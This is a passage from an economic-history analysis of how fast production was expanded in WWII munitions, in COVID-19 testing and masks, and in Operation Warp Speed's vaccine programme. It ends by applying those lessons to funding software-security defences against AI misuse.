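The results largely support the economists. Excluding construction, the official munitions goal for 1942 was $47.7 billion, and May had suggested $34.4 billion. Actual output was $31.6 billion, but this figure uses 1943 costs, so the comparison is rough. In 1943 factories built about 86,000 aircraft, far below Roosevelt's goal and below the 112,000 that the committee had thought possible, though the average aircraft was growing heavier. But the sceptics were sometimes too cautious. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, doubted that industry could supply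 armed forces of 10.8 million, and it eventually supplied over a million more.

Lacey's subtitle credits economists with winning the war, a large claim for a dispute over budgets. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, argues more narrowly that the dispute led to a key decision about their size.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

After reducing the total, the government still had to decide who would get the available metal. At first it ranked contracts by priority, and manufacturers had to fill the highest-ranked first. Officials and contractors gave the top rating, A-1, to so much work that it soon did little to distinguish urgent contracts from others. The government divided A-1 into ten grades and then added higher ones, but those also came to cover too much work.

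The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this contest with quotas for steel, copper and aluminium. The Army, Navy and other agencies reported what they needed, and the War Production Board compared the total with expected supply and gave each a fixed amount. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed numbered allotments down to their suppliers until the orders reached the mills. An agency without enough steel for its tanks had to plan fewer tanks. In the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel and received quotas for about 16.7 million.

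Many historians have treated the plan as the turning point in war production. R. Elberton Smith's official history of Army procurement compared the plan's launch to D-Day. Eliot Janeway, an early and influential writer on the subject, pointed to the huge rise in output between 1942 and 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the dates do not fit. The board announced the plan in November 1942, began trying it out in April 1943 and made it compulsory only in July. By then munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Copper production had peaked in June, and agencies soon began leaving part of their quotas unused. The plan was itself an attempt to build capacity, and the surviving files suggest that the board struggled to find enough experienced people to run it.

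Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the slow start mainly to the time needed to build factories, and credit high profits and wages with drawing companies and workers into war production. They provide strong evidence against the claim that the plan greatly increased total output. Their evidence is less conclusive about whether the plan sent metal to the right weapons, because in an index of all munitions, a badly needed landing craft counts the same as a surplus tank of equal cost.

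### More output, lower productivity

American factories built more than 231,000 aircraft during the war years, and tank production rose from about 1,000 in 1935–1940 to nearly 88,000 in 1940–1945, according to *Acquisition in World War II*. In 1943 Joseph Stalin told Roosevelt that the Allies would have lost without American machines. Gropman accepts that this production was decisive but argues that it was not a miracle, because the country had raw materials, a skilled workforce and oceans that protected its factories from bombing.

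Field (2023) goes further, arguing in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that mobilisation made American manufacturing less productive. He estimates that total factor productivity, the amount produced from a given quantity of labour and capital, fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, or about a tenth in all. Companies had switched from products they knew well to unfamiliar ones, and plants stood idle when rubber or metal ran short. Other firms hoarded materials in case they could not get more.

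This can be true despite the shipyards' record and Landon-Lane and Rockoff's calculation that output per munitions worker almost quadrupled between September 1941 and September 1943. Munitions workers improved quickly from a very poor start, while the country was moving millions of people out of work they already did well. Kuznets estimated that even in early 1943, war industries were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939.

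The wartime estimates are uncertain because contracts often repaid a manufacturer's costs plus a profit, which made the price of a bomber a poor measure of its value. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 avoids most of this problem, since the country was largely making peacetime goods in both years. Productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year over that period, which is evidence against the popular belief that wartime experience laid the basis for postwar growth.

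During the war, lower productivity was worth accepting to get bombers and ships that the country urgently needed. But as a result, each new weapon took more labour and material than peacetime experience suggested, and planners were already promising more than the economy could make.

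## Virus tests and protective equipment in early 2020

When a new coronavirus reached the United States in January 2020, health officials needed tests to find infected people and masks to protect hospital staff. Both were small and cheap compared with a wartime bomber, and American companies already made similar products. Yet most American laboratories could not test for the virus until the end of February, and hospitals were short of masks for much of the year.

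### Seven weeks to a working test

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of an unexplained pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan, China, on December 31, 2019. China published the virus's genome on January 10. Scientists can design a test from the genome alone, because the usual method, PCR, copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. A PCR test requires primers, short pieces of DNA that mark where the copying starts, and a probe that glows as the copies build up.

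The CDC gave the job of developing its COVID-19 test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000. According to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General, the lead scientist asked for about 20 extra staff on January 15 and got about 13, some of them part-time. The team also needed synthetic viral material to check the test, but outside manufacturers could not supply any for at least two weeks. A second CDC laboratory therefore made the material while it was also making the primers and probes, two jobs it normally kept apart because a trace of the viral material could spoil the test.

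The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, authorised the kit on February 4, one day after receiving the complete application. The CDC began shipping it on February 5, before finishing its own quality checks. Ten state and local public health laboratories had reported problems by February 10, and 26 had done so by February 12. The kits were giving positive signals in samples that contained no virus.

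*Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), the CDC's own review, found two separate faults in the test kit. The kit tested for three regions of the virus's genome, named N1, N2 and N3. The N1 part reacted in 2 percent of virus-free samples, which sequencing traced to contamination with synthetic material that the CDC had made at about the same time as the kit. The N3 part reacted in 97 percent because of a design flaw that let its probe stick to one of its primers. An FDA official who visited the CDC in late February 2020 had concluded that the design was sound and blamed contamination alone.

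The quickest remedy, which required no manufacturing, was for laboratories to leave out N3. The CDC had included N3 mainly in case the virus mutated. The CDC began considering ways to rescue the existing kits on February 15, and the FDA let laboratories drop N3 on February 26, after seeing data showing that the results would still be accurate. Many laboratories had waited 16 days for permission to use the working parts of a kit they already had. By February 28 the CDC had also sent out a corrected kit, 49 days after China published the genome.

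CDC staff told the auditors that they had worked around the clock under daily pressure to "make it happen", while some colleagues elsewhere in the agency were out of the office when the team needed them. More pressure on the small team would probably have caused more mistakes. Extra staff and a separate room would have helped, and the CDC could have found both if its managers had treated the test as an agency-wide emergency.

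Haste caused similar trouble in Europe. *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* (Mögling, Meijer et al., 2020) describes ten laboratories that received contaminated primers and probes from commercial suppliers. Three had to postpone national or regional testing by 7 to 14 days, and three others had to delay testing in their own facilities by 2 to 7 days. The damage was smaller than in the United States partly because 38 laboratories in 24 European countries could test for the virus by January 29, so one contaminated batch could not stop them all.

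### How the emergency declaration added a step

An American hospital or university laboratory can usually design a test and use it on patients without asking the FDA. The FDA claimed the power to review such tests but had long chosen not to use it, a policy called enforcement discretion. *RADx-UP Testing Core*, an account of a federal testing programme, describes this as one of two routes for tests to reach patients early in the pandemic. The other was emergency use authorisation, which lets the FDA accept weaker evidence than normal approval requires.

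On February 4 the health secretary declared that the outbreak justified emergency authorisations for tests, which gave manufacturers a faster route to market. But the FDA now expected every laboratory to obtain an authorisation before testing patients for the new virus, even with a test of its own design, which would not have needed one in ordinary times.

Few could complete that step quickly. A laboratory had to prove that its test worked, and hardly any had samples of the virus. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) reports that 173 of 226 developers who tried to get such material found it at least somewhat difficult. Many laboratories did not know they could apply. A state health official interviewed for *Preparing for the next pandemic*, a study of Florida's response, recalled a warning that running the state's own test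 would put federal funding at risk, and said Florida had been unable to track the virus from February 2 to February 28.

The FDA was slow to notice the shortage because it dealt with the companies and agencies that developed tests, not with the laboratories that used them. It assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the CDC's kit. On February 21 the CDC told the FDA that only seven were, but said that these and its own laboratories in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. This was easier to believe because the CDC's rules made so few people eligible for a test that a tiny supply could look sufficient. Fortune (2020) reported that the rules had excluded people without symptoms who had neither travelled to an affected country nor met a confirmed patient.

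On February 24 the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. The FDA changed its policy five days later, on February 29. Qualified laboratories could start using a test as soon as they had checked it and notified the agency, and had 15 business days to send in an application. Seven laboratories did so within a week, and 65 by late March.

The rule clearly delayed some laboratories, since several were ready within days of the change. But the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, oversimplified when it blamed rigid regulation for the loss of six weeks, because the shortage of samples would have held many laboratories back anyway.

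The old policy had also prevented some errors. Of the first seven tests that laboratories introduced under the new policy, one had to be withdrawn because of contamination, and three had problems with their design or validation. The FDA later found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications for laboratory-made tests. From March 16 it also let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without authorisation. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, and on May 4 the FDA tightened the policy. GAO reviewed these decisions and recommended that the FDA define its policy on enforcement discretion for future emergencies, MedTech Dive reported.

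### South Korea's ten days

South Korea confirmed its first case on January 20, at almost the same time as the United States. A week later, when South Korea had four known cases, health officials called representatives of more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. According to The Japan Times (2020), the officials asked the companies for a test immediately and promised swift approval.

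South Korea's disease control agency invited applications on January 28 and published its own testing method the next day, so that companies could use it as a model. The first commercial test received emergency authorisation on February 4, the same day as the CDC's kit. By February 7, staff at 47 medical institutions had completed training, passed proficiency tests and started work, which raised national capacity from 2,000 tests a day to 20,000. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), who report these dates in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, work for the agency and have reason to present its record favourably. On February 18 the agency reported a case linked to a church in Daegu, and when it began testing about 9,000 church members two days later, the laboratories it needed had been ready for almost two weeks.

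Park and colleagues count ten days from the decision to involve private laboratories until those laboratories began testing. The same work took about 60 days for the Zika virus in 2016. The compression is 0.17, but both cases were emergencies, and most of the time saved came from earlier preparation. Officials in 2020 could reuse the procedures they had written for Zika, and the tests used the same PCR method. Park and colleagues warn that the work would take longer for a wholly unfamiliar pathogen, or in a country that had to import its test materials.

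South Korea had made these preparations after responding poorly to an outbreak of MERS, a related coronavirus, in 2015. A traveller brought in the virus, which infected 186 people, many of them in hospitals. No approved test materials existed, and officials lost time working out which products sold for research were reliable enough for patients. Afterwards the government created an emergency authorisation for tests and a standing group of officials and private experts that met regularly.

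*Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) recounts that Korean experts had recommended copying the American authorisation law. Congress passed that law in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, and Kim argues that it suited the mass distribution of treatments better than mass testing. This fits the FDA's later speed with vaccines but is an incomplete explanation, because the FDA had already used the law for Zika tests. A more direct cause of the difference between the two countries was that Korean officials recruited many manufacturers at the start, while American officials relied on one kit and had no plan in case it failed.

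### Test numbers from February to April

The United States took months to catch up with South Korea in total tests per million people:

| Date in 2020 | South Korea | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20 | 230 | Fewer than 5 | Our World in Data's *Total COVID-19 tests per 1,000 people* |
| March 8 | 3,700 | 5 | Business Insider |
| March 17 | More than 5,000 | About 125 | Progressive Policy Institute |
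| March 24–25 | About 6,700 | About 1,300 | *Trump’s Faulty Testing Claims* |

The early American figures are rough because the government did not publish complete data, and the March 17 figures count people instead of tests. These problems are far too small to explain the gap. By April 17 the United States had overtaken South Korea, according to the FactCheck.org article *Testing, By the Numbers*.

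Daily testing rose quickly once laboratories and companies could take part. *The Lost Weeks of COVID-19 Testing in the United States* (Peake, Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2020) reports that on March 13 the United States was carrying out 19 tests a day per million people, or about 6,300 in total, against 267 per million in South Korea. By the end of the month the country was running more than 100,000 a day, about sixteen times as many, according to Our World in Data's *Testing early, testing late*. Growth then slowed. In late April laboratories were testing one to two million people a week, according to *United States response to the COVID-19 pandemic, January–November 2020*.

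Testing could grow so quickly because the machines and trained staff already existed. Contractors making the CDC's test had released more than a million tests by the first week of March and more than ten million by the third. Shortages of nasal swabs and chemicals then limited testing. The national stockpile held neither, and military aircraft flew swabs in from northern Italy. The FDA let laboratories substitute other supplies without a new authorisation, but this helped only where a substitute existed.

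Peake and colleagues suggest that early testing kept South Korea's outbreak small, though they call this a conjecture. By the beginning of May, the United States had more than a million confirmed cases, about a hundred times as many as South Korea, with six times the population. South Korea also traced contacts, isolated patients and encouraged everyone to wear masks, so testing alone does not explain the difference. But officials could not trace or isolate infected people they had not found. The lack of tests therefore delayed both recognition of the outbreak and every measure that depended on knowing where the virus was.

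### The mask stockpile

An N95 mask fits tightly and filters out at least 95 percent of very small particles. In early 2020, the federal government's stockpile of medical supplies held about 12 million usable N95s and another 5 million past their expiry date. HHS estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic. The usable stock would have covered about 0.3 percent of that.

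The stockpile was much larger before the influenza pandemic of 2009, when the government distributed about 85 million N95s from it and never replaced most of them. Congress limited the stockpile's budget in the following years, and its managers gave priority to drugs and vaccines that had no commercial market, such as those against anthrax and smallpox. This choice was defensible because hospitals could normally buy masks from ordinary suppliers, but in a pandemic every hospital needed more masks at once.

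The largest American manufacturer, 3M, had prepared better. After the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 it installed spare production lines and left them idle for emergencies. It started them in January 2020 and within about two months had doubled its worldwide output to roughly 100 million masks a month. In its American factories, growth beyond the spare capacity took longer:

| Month in 2020 | 3M's monthly N95 output in the United States |
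|---|---|
| January | About 22 million |
| March | 35 million |
| June | About 50 million |
| October | About 95 million |

Other companies also increased production. Honeywell, for example, expected its new lines in Rhode Island and Arizona to make a combined 20 million masks a month. Even at their October rate, 3M's American factories would have needed about three years to make 3.5 billion masks.

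The filter is the hardest part of a mask to make. A machine blows melted plastic through rows of tiny nozzles to form a web of very fine fibres, which is then electrically charged to help it catch particles. Only a few companies build these "melt-blown" lines, which cost millions of dollars each. In March 2020 the German manufacturer Reicofil said making and assembling one would take at least five to six months. It later offered delivery in about three and a half months, roughly 60 to 70 percent of its earlier estimate, but that was still far too slow to help hospitals that spring.

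### What the Defense Production Act could speed up

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business, control the distribution of scarce goods and pay for new factories. President Donald Trump invoked it on March 18, 2020, and on April 2 he told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to use it to obtain masks from 3M.

The first of these powers works at once, but it only changes who gets the masks. By late March, 3M was already sending health care about 90 percent of the masks it made in the United States. Congress had helped by protecting manufacturers from lawsuits if hospitals used masks certified for construction and other industrial work. That change took effect within days and got existing masks to hospitals faster than a new factory could have made more.

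Paying for factories increased the supply, but slowly. In May the Defense Department gave 3M a $126 million contract to make another 26 million masks a month, starting in October, because the company first had to buy machines, secure raw materials and expand its buildings. A contract signed four months earlier, in January, would probably have produced those masks by early summer, and the act could not make up for that delay.

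The government also tried to keep masks in the country. 3M said officials had asked it to stop exporting masks from the United States to Canada and Latin America. The company objected that hospitals there depended on its supply, and that other countries might retaliate and leave the United States with fewer masks overall. On April 6 the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks over three months, mostly from its factory in China, and continue its exports. FEMA restricted exports of N95s the same week but made exceptions.

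The agreement shows how export bans could backfire. The imports amounted to about 55 million masks a month, more than 3M was then making in the United States, and they depended on China allowing the exports. China had kept most of its output at home in February, and France, Germany and dozens of other countries also restricted exports that spring. A ban can protect a country's hospitals for a few weeks, but when many governments impose one, masks stop reaching the places with the worst outbreaks, and manufacturers lose access to materials from abroad.

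American states, hospitals and FEMA also bid against one another for the same shipments. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, compared the process to bidding on eBay against 49 other states, and said masks that had cost 85 cents were selling for $7. Higher prices gave companies a reason to expand, but in the short run they mostly determined who got the existing masks. South Korea avoided some of this competition. In late February its government announced that it would buy half of the country's mask production, and it then shipped the masks at a discount to about 23,000 pharmacies.

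### Whether more urgency would have helped

The delays had different causes, and greater urgency would have shortened some much more than others:

| Delay | Length | Kind | Likely effect of more urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty CDC kits | About 3 weeks | Institutional | Harmful without more staff and space |
| Permission to leave out N3 | 16 days | Institutional | Large, if the agencies had shared data sooner |
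| Only one authorised test | 25 days | Institutional | Large, since the FDA changed the rule five days after laboratories asked |
| New mask lines at 3M | About 5 months | Physical | Small once the company had the order |
| No large federal mask orders | January to March | Failure to recognise the danger | Large, but officials were not yet alarmed |

The last of these delays is the hardest to excuse, because some people had recognised the danger in time. On January 22, the day after the CDC announced the first American case, the Texas mask manufacturer Prestige Ameritech told HHS that it had four unused N95 lines. It said that the lines would be difficult and expensive to restart but could make about 7 million masks a month, nearly a third of what 3M was making in the United States. HHS did not take up the offer. The company would still have had to hire and train workers, but it already had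 the machines, which other manufacturers would wait months for.

In 2015 HHS commissioned a design for a machine that could make 1.5 million masks a day during a pandemic. The manufacturer O&M Halyard delivered the plans in 2018, but HHS did not pay to have the machine built. The design alone was of little use in 2020, because someone would still have had to build the machine and find enough filter material for it.

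## Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense ran it together. The FDA authorised the first vaccine on December 11, 210 days after the announcement and 11 months after China published the virus's genome.

Vaccines have usually taken more than ten years to develop, according to the scientific review *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. *Disease X ver1.0*, an article from early in the pandemic, gives a range of 10 to 20 years and a previous record of five. Counting from January 2020, COVID-19 vaccines took about 9% as long as a ten-year norm and 18% as long as the record. Much of the time was saved because the government paid for later steps before anyone knew whether the earlier ones had worked. But this count leaves out years of research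 that scientists had already finished.

### The usual order and the order in 2020

A vaccine developer normally completes most of one stage before paying for the next. The usual lengths below are rough, since they vary widely between diseases:

| Stage | What happens | Usual length | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Scientists choose a part of the virus to target | 2–4 years | Finished January 13, 2020 |
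| Laboratory and animal tests | Researchers look for harm and for an immune response | 1–2 years | From January, partly alongside human trials |
| Phase 1 trial | Usually fewer than 100 volunteers try the vaccine, mainly to check its safety | 1–2 years | Began March 16 |
| Phase 2 trial | Dozens to hundreds of volunteers help to find common side effects and signs that it works | 2 years or more | Began May 29 |
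| Phase 3 trial | Thousands of volunteers show whether it prevents disease | 2–4 years | Began July 27 |
| Review | The regulator checks the results and the manufacturing process | About 1 year | November 30 to December 18 |

Companies work in this order partly to limit their losses, since each stage costs more than the last and its results help them judge whether to pay for the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) cites one company that said it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but spent three weeks in 2020.

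Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1, though each first gathered safety and immune response data from a small group. At least half of the companies began human trials before completing some of their animal studies. They relied on results from other vaccines made with the same technology, or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. One company didn't look for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed, which was a drawback when doses were scarce.

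The main loss of safety information came from shorter follow-up. The first two authorisations rested on a median of two months' observation after the second dose, while a normal application includes at least six months. In April 2021 federal agencies recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six recipients developed a rare type of blood clot. Overlapping the trials probably did not cause regulators to miss this danger. Millions of people had received the vaccine by then, and even a slow trial with tens of thousands of volunteers would be unlikely to detect so rare an effect. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* notes that companies submitted more efficacy data than is typical for a new vaccine.

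### Paying before the results

At-risk investment means paying for a later step before knowing whether an earlier one has succeeded. Ford did this at Willow Run when it built a bomber factory before the Army had settled the design. With a vaccine, the largest gamble is to equip a factory and make doses during the trials. This can get a working vaccine to people months earlier, but the doses are worthless if the vaccine fails.

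The gamble is worthwhile if

p × T × V > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the vaccine works, T the number of months saved, V the value of having it a month earlier, and C the money lost if it fails. The formula assumes that a successful vaccine would need the factory anyway. Suppose that a $1 billion factory has no other use, that the vaccine has a 30 percent chance of working and that building early saves six months. The investment then pays if each month is worth more than about $390 million.

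Each month without a vaccine cost the world a great deal in 2020, but a company usually earns the same price for a dose whether it delivers in January or July. This gap is the economic case for having a government carry the risk. In *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), Ahuja, Athey and colleagues concluded that buyers who want vaccines sooner should pay directly for manufacturing capacity and bear most of the risk of failure, while keeping some reward for speed.

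The US government did roughly this with five of its six suppliers. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) sets out the first production contracts, each for 100 million doses:

| Company | Technology | Date and value | When the government paid | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020, $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | August 2020, $1.2 billion | As the company met milestones | December 18, 2020 |
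| Janssen | Viral vector | August 2020, $1.0 billion | As the company met milestones | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | October 2020, $1.2 billion | As the company met milestones | None |
| Novavax | Protein | July 2020, $1.6 billion | As the company met milestones | July 2022 |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | July 2020, $1.8 billion | As the company met milestones | None |

Moderna had also received $430 million in April for trials and other development work. Its production contract paid $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorised the vaccine by January 31, 2021, which gave the company a reason to hurry. If a vaccine failed, the government could end most of these contracts and would owe only for work already done.

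The initial deals and the development awards together came to about $12.8 billion. By mid-March 2021, the government had committed at least $20 billion. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the programme's total vaccine purchase orders at $29.2 billion. The figures differ partly because officials kept ordering more doses once they knew which vaccines worked.

Pfizer's success complicates the case for the programme. The company took no American money for development, would have received nothing if its vaccine had failed, and still finished first. But its partner BioNTech had a German government grant of up to €375 million, and the American order guaranteed Pfizer a buyer. Pfizer could also pay for its own factories, while Moderna had never sold a vaccine. Without Warp Speed, the first authorisation might well have come on the same day, but the United States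 would probably have had fewer doses in the following months and less to fall back on if Pfizer's trial had gone badly.

At-risk spending in Australia ended in a loss. *Disease X ver1.0* describes a plan from early March 2020, two months before Warp Speed, to manufacture a vaccine at full scale during its trials. The Queensland and federal governments and private donors paid for it. In December the developers abandoned the vaccine because some volunteers who had received it tested falsely positive for HIV.

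### Six candidates at once

Buying several candidates protected the government against such failures. If six candidates each have a 30 percent chance of success, and the result of one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all six fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 12 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and the candidates were not independent. All six taught the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein that it uses to enter cells. If the spike had been a poor target, all six would have failed together.

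Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the target was unsound and every candidate would fail. For each candidate's overall chance of success to stay at 30 percent, its chance with a sound target must be 37.5 percent. The chance that at least one of the six succeeds is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁶), or about 75 percent.

| Number of candidates | Chance of a success if independent | Chance of a success if the shared target may fail |
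|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 66% | 60% |
| 6 | 88% | 75% |
| 12 | 99% | 80% |

When vaccine candidates share a weakness, adding more of them soon stops helping. In this example, no number of spike vaccines could raise the chance of success above 80 percent, so a buyer would do better to add one vaccine with a different target.

Warp Speed backed two vaccine candidates in each of three technologies, so a problem with mRNA would have left four candidates. An mRNA vaccine delivers genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the coronavirus's spike protein, and no mRNA vaccine had ever been licensed. A viral vector vaccine carries similar instructions inside a harmless virus. A protein vaccine contains the spike protein itself and uses a method already proven against hepatitis B.

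The candidates shared some factories, however. Emergent BioSolutions made both AstraZeneca's and Janssen's vaccines in Baltimore, and in early 2021 ingredients from AstraZeneca's contaminated a batch of Janssen's, ruining up to 15 million doses.

At least five of the six vaccines won authorisation somewhere in the world. If each had had an independent 30 percent chance, a result that good would have occurred only about once in a hundred tries. Either the odds were better than that or, as seems likely, the candidates tended to succeed together because they shared a target. The result is therefore weak evidence that backing six candidates would work as well against another danger.

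### The value of earlier doses

Healthcare Economist, a blog, summarises estimates by Ahuja and colleagues that in early 2021 the pandemic killed about 300,000 people and reduced world output by about $500 billion each month. At that rate, the first $20 billion of American spending equalled little more than a day of lost world output.

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), by a group of economists that included several of the same researchers, estimated that the capacity to make 3 billion vaccine courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 a course. Governments were paying tens of dollars a course at most. Adding capacity for another billion courses a year could bring widespread immunisation forward by more than four months.

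The average overstates the value of an extra factory, because the first doses go to the people most at risk. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists, estimated that going from 2 billion to 3 billion courses was worth $2.4 trillion, or $2,400 a course. He also complained that governments had spent far less than the group advised.

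These economists were defending their own advice, and their figures depend on assumptions about the value of a life and how quickly economies would have recovered anyway. They are also global figures, and no one knows how much of the world's capacity existed because of Warp Speed. But if the programme was responsible for even 1 percent of that $2.4 trillion, its benefits were worth $24 billion, more than the $20 billion the government had committed by March 2021.

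### Waiting for volunteers to fall ill

A phase 3 vaccine trial can't finish until enough volunteers have caught the disease. Pfizer's trial began on July 27 and enrolled about 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. Pfizer planned to do the final analysis after 164 cases. By the middle of November there had been 170, with 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Since the groups were about equally large, the vaccine had prevented 1 − 8/162, or about 95 percent, of the cases that would otherwise have occurred.

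More money could enroll more volunteers in a vaccine trial, but the trial's length also depended on how fast the virus was spreading. If 15,000 people receive a placebo and 0.5 percent of them fall ill each month, that group reaches 150 cases in two months. If only 0.1 percent fall ill each month, it takes ten months. The United States had failed to contain the virus, and cases rose steeply that autumn, which shortened the trials. A country with a well-controlled outbreak would have waited longer for results.

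The FDA also asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. Because Pfizer's two injections were three weeks apart, a typical participant had to spend nearly three months in the trial, no matter how many volunteers fell ill. Some researchers wanted to save time by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. But Britain approved the first study to deliberately infect people with the coronavirus only in February 2021, and results from healthy young adults might not have applied to the elderly.

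Officials could shorten the preparations for the trials. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* reports that in April 2020 researchers conceived a national network for the phase 3 trials and had it working within Warp Speed by May, largely by using existing clinics and laboratories. The trials still could not all start together, because some companies took longer to make the vaccine for them.

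### 63.7 million doses by the end of January

Warp Speed had a target of 300 million vaccine doses. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, it aimed to deliver all of them by January 2021. GAO cites the HHS website, where the goal was to deliver only the initial doses by then. The programme met this easier goal weeks early. By January 31, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 21 percent of the target and enough to give two doses to some 32 million people.

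Even with early payment, making a new vaccine in large quantities was difficult. Most vaccine factories were already busy before the pandemic, and a new production line starts slowly and speeds up in steps. Factories that put vaccine into sterile vials were also scarce. At one plant, managers waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week, and they had trouble hiring experienced supervisors.

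The government sent 16 Defense Department employees to check quality at two plants, sped up visas for foreign technicians and used the Defense Production Act to put COVID-19 vaccine orders ahead of others. Putting these orders first partly moved the shortage elsewhere, and by March 2021 officials were reporting that it had begun to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine.

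Output then rose quickly. According to GAO, companies released an average of 8 million doses a week until mid-February and 24 million a week from late February to late March. The total reached 226 million on March 29. At that pace, it would pass 300 million in roughly three more weeks, about eleven weeks after the end of January. That delay is short for a new vaccine, but hundreds of thousands of Americans had died before most people could get vaccinated.

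### The last step, in clinics

Local vaccine delivery received far less money and attention than development. Before vaccinations began on December 14, the CDC had made about $340 million available to states and cities to prepare, compared with roughly $13 billion for the vaccines. The government did not plan to pay out $140 million of that preparation money until December 15.

By December 30 the federal government had distributed about 12.4 million doses, but only about 2.8 million people had received one. Officials had spoken of vaccinating 20 million by the end of the year. Local health officials and hospitals told GAO that they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when, so they could not book staff or appointments. Some had not taken part in the federal planning exercises, which mainly involved state governments. In January the health secretary recommended opening vaccination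 to everyone over 65 before more doses were available.

These problems were easier to fix than a shortage of factories. By March 27, clinics had reported giving 147.8 million of the 180.6 million doses distributed, or 82 percent. Giving states money and delivery forecasts in the summer could have prevented much of the early confusion. It was already clear then that any successful vaccine would need clinics, so preparing them would have been a much safer investment than building a factory for one candidate.

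Poorer countries waited longest. Nine months after the first approvals, 8 percent of Africans and fewer than half of people worldwide had received a vaccine.

### Research finished before the pandemic

Scientists at Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) already knew what to build when they received the virus's genome, so they were able to settle their vaccine's design within days, on January 13, 2020. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later.

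The spike protein changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and the best antibodies recognise its shape before fusion. While working on MERS, the coronavirus behind South Korea's 2015 outbreak, NIH scientists and their university partners found they could hold the spike in that earlier shape by replacing two of its building blocks with proline, a stiffer one. They published the method in 2017 and made the same two changes to the new virus's spike in 2020. All of Warp Speed's candidates except AstraZeneca's used this method.

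The mRNA technology was older still. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that the body would not attack it, work that later won them a Nobel Prize. In October 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA methods. Other vaccine candidates also built on earlier work. Janssen had used the same viral vector against Ebola, and Sanofi adapted a method from one of its flu vaccines. One company already had more than ten animal safety studies of its technology and saw no need for new ones.

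Moderna's vaccine took just over seven years if counted from the DARPA grant, which is a compression of about 0.7 against a ten-year norm instead of 0.09. The longer count understates how much the emergency sped up the work, since nobody was working on this virus in 2013, but the shorter count leaves out earlier discoveries that took most of a decade. If the new virus had come from a family that scientists had barely studied, the same money would have sped up development much less.

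### Using the method against AI misuse

Warp Speed had a known goal, a vaccine against one virus whose genome was public, and trials gave a clear test of success. Companies could carry out several expensive steps at once, and the government was willing to pay for steps that might prove useless. Defences against AI misuse only partly meet these conditions.

Software repair fits the Warp Speed model fairly well. *Operation Patchlight*, published in August 2025 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed a programme in which AI companies, security experts and the government would secure open-source code and critical infrastructure. It put the direct cost at $2.4 billion over three years, about an eighth of what Warp Speed had committed by March 2021. Programmers can repair thousands of programs at the same time and test each repair by trying the attack again. But no test can show that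 a large program has no flaws left, and the next AI model may find some that today's models miss.

Delivery is also likely to slow software defences. In *Bugmageddon?* (2026), Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install repairs for flaws that one AI model had found. Outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration suggested that hurried repairs were breaking systems. Small hospitals and water companies can't hire 1,000 contractors, so a programme that paid to find flaws but left these organisations to install the repairs alone would repeat Warp Speed's neglect of local clinics.

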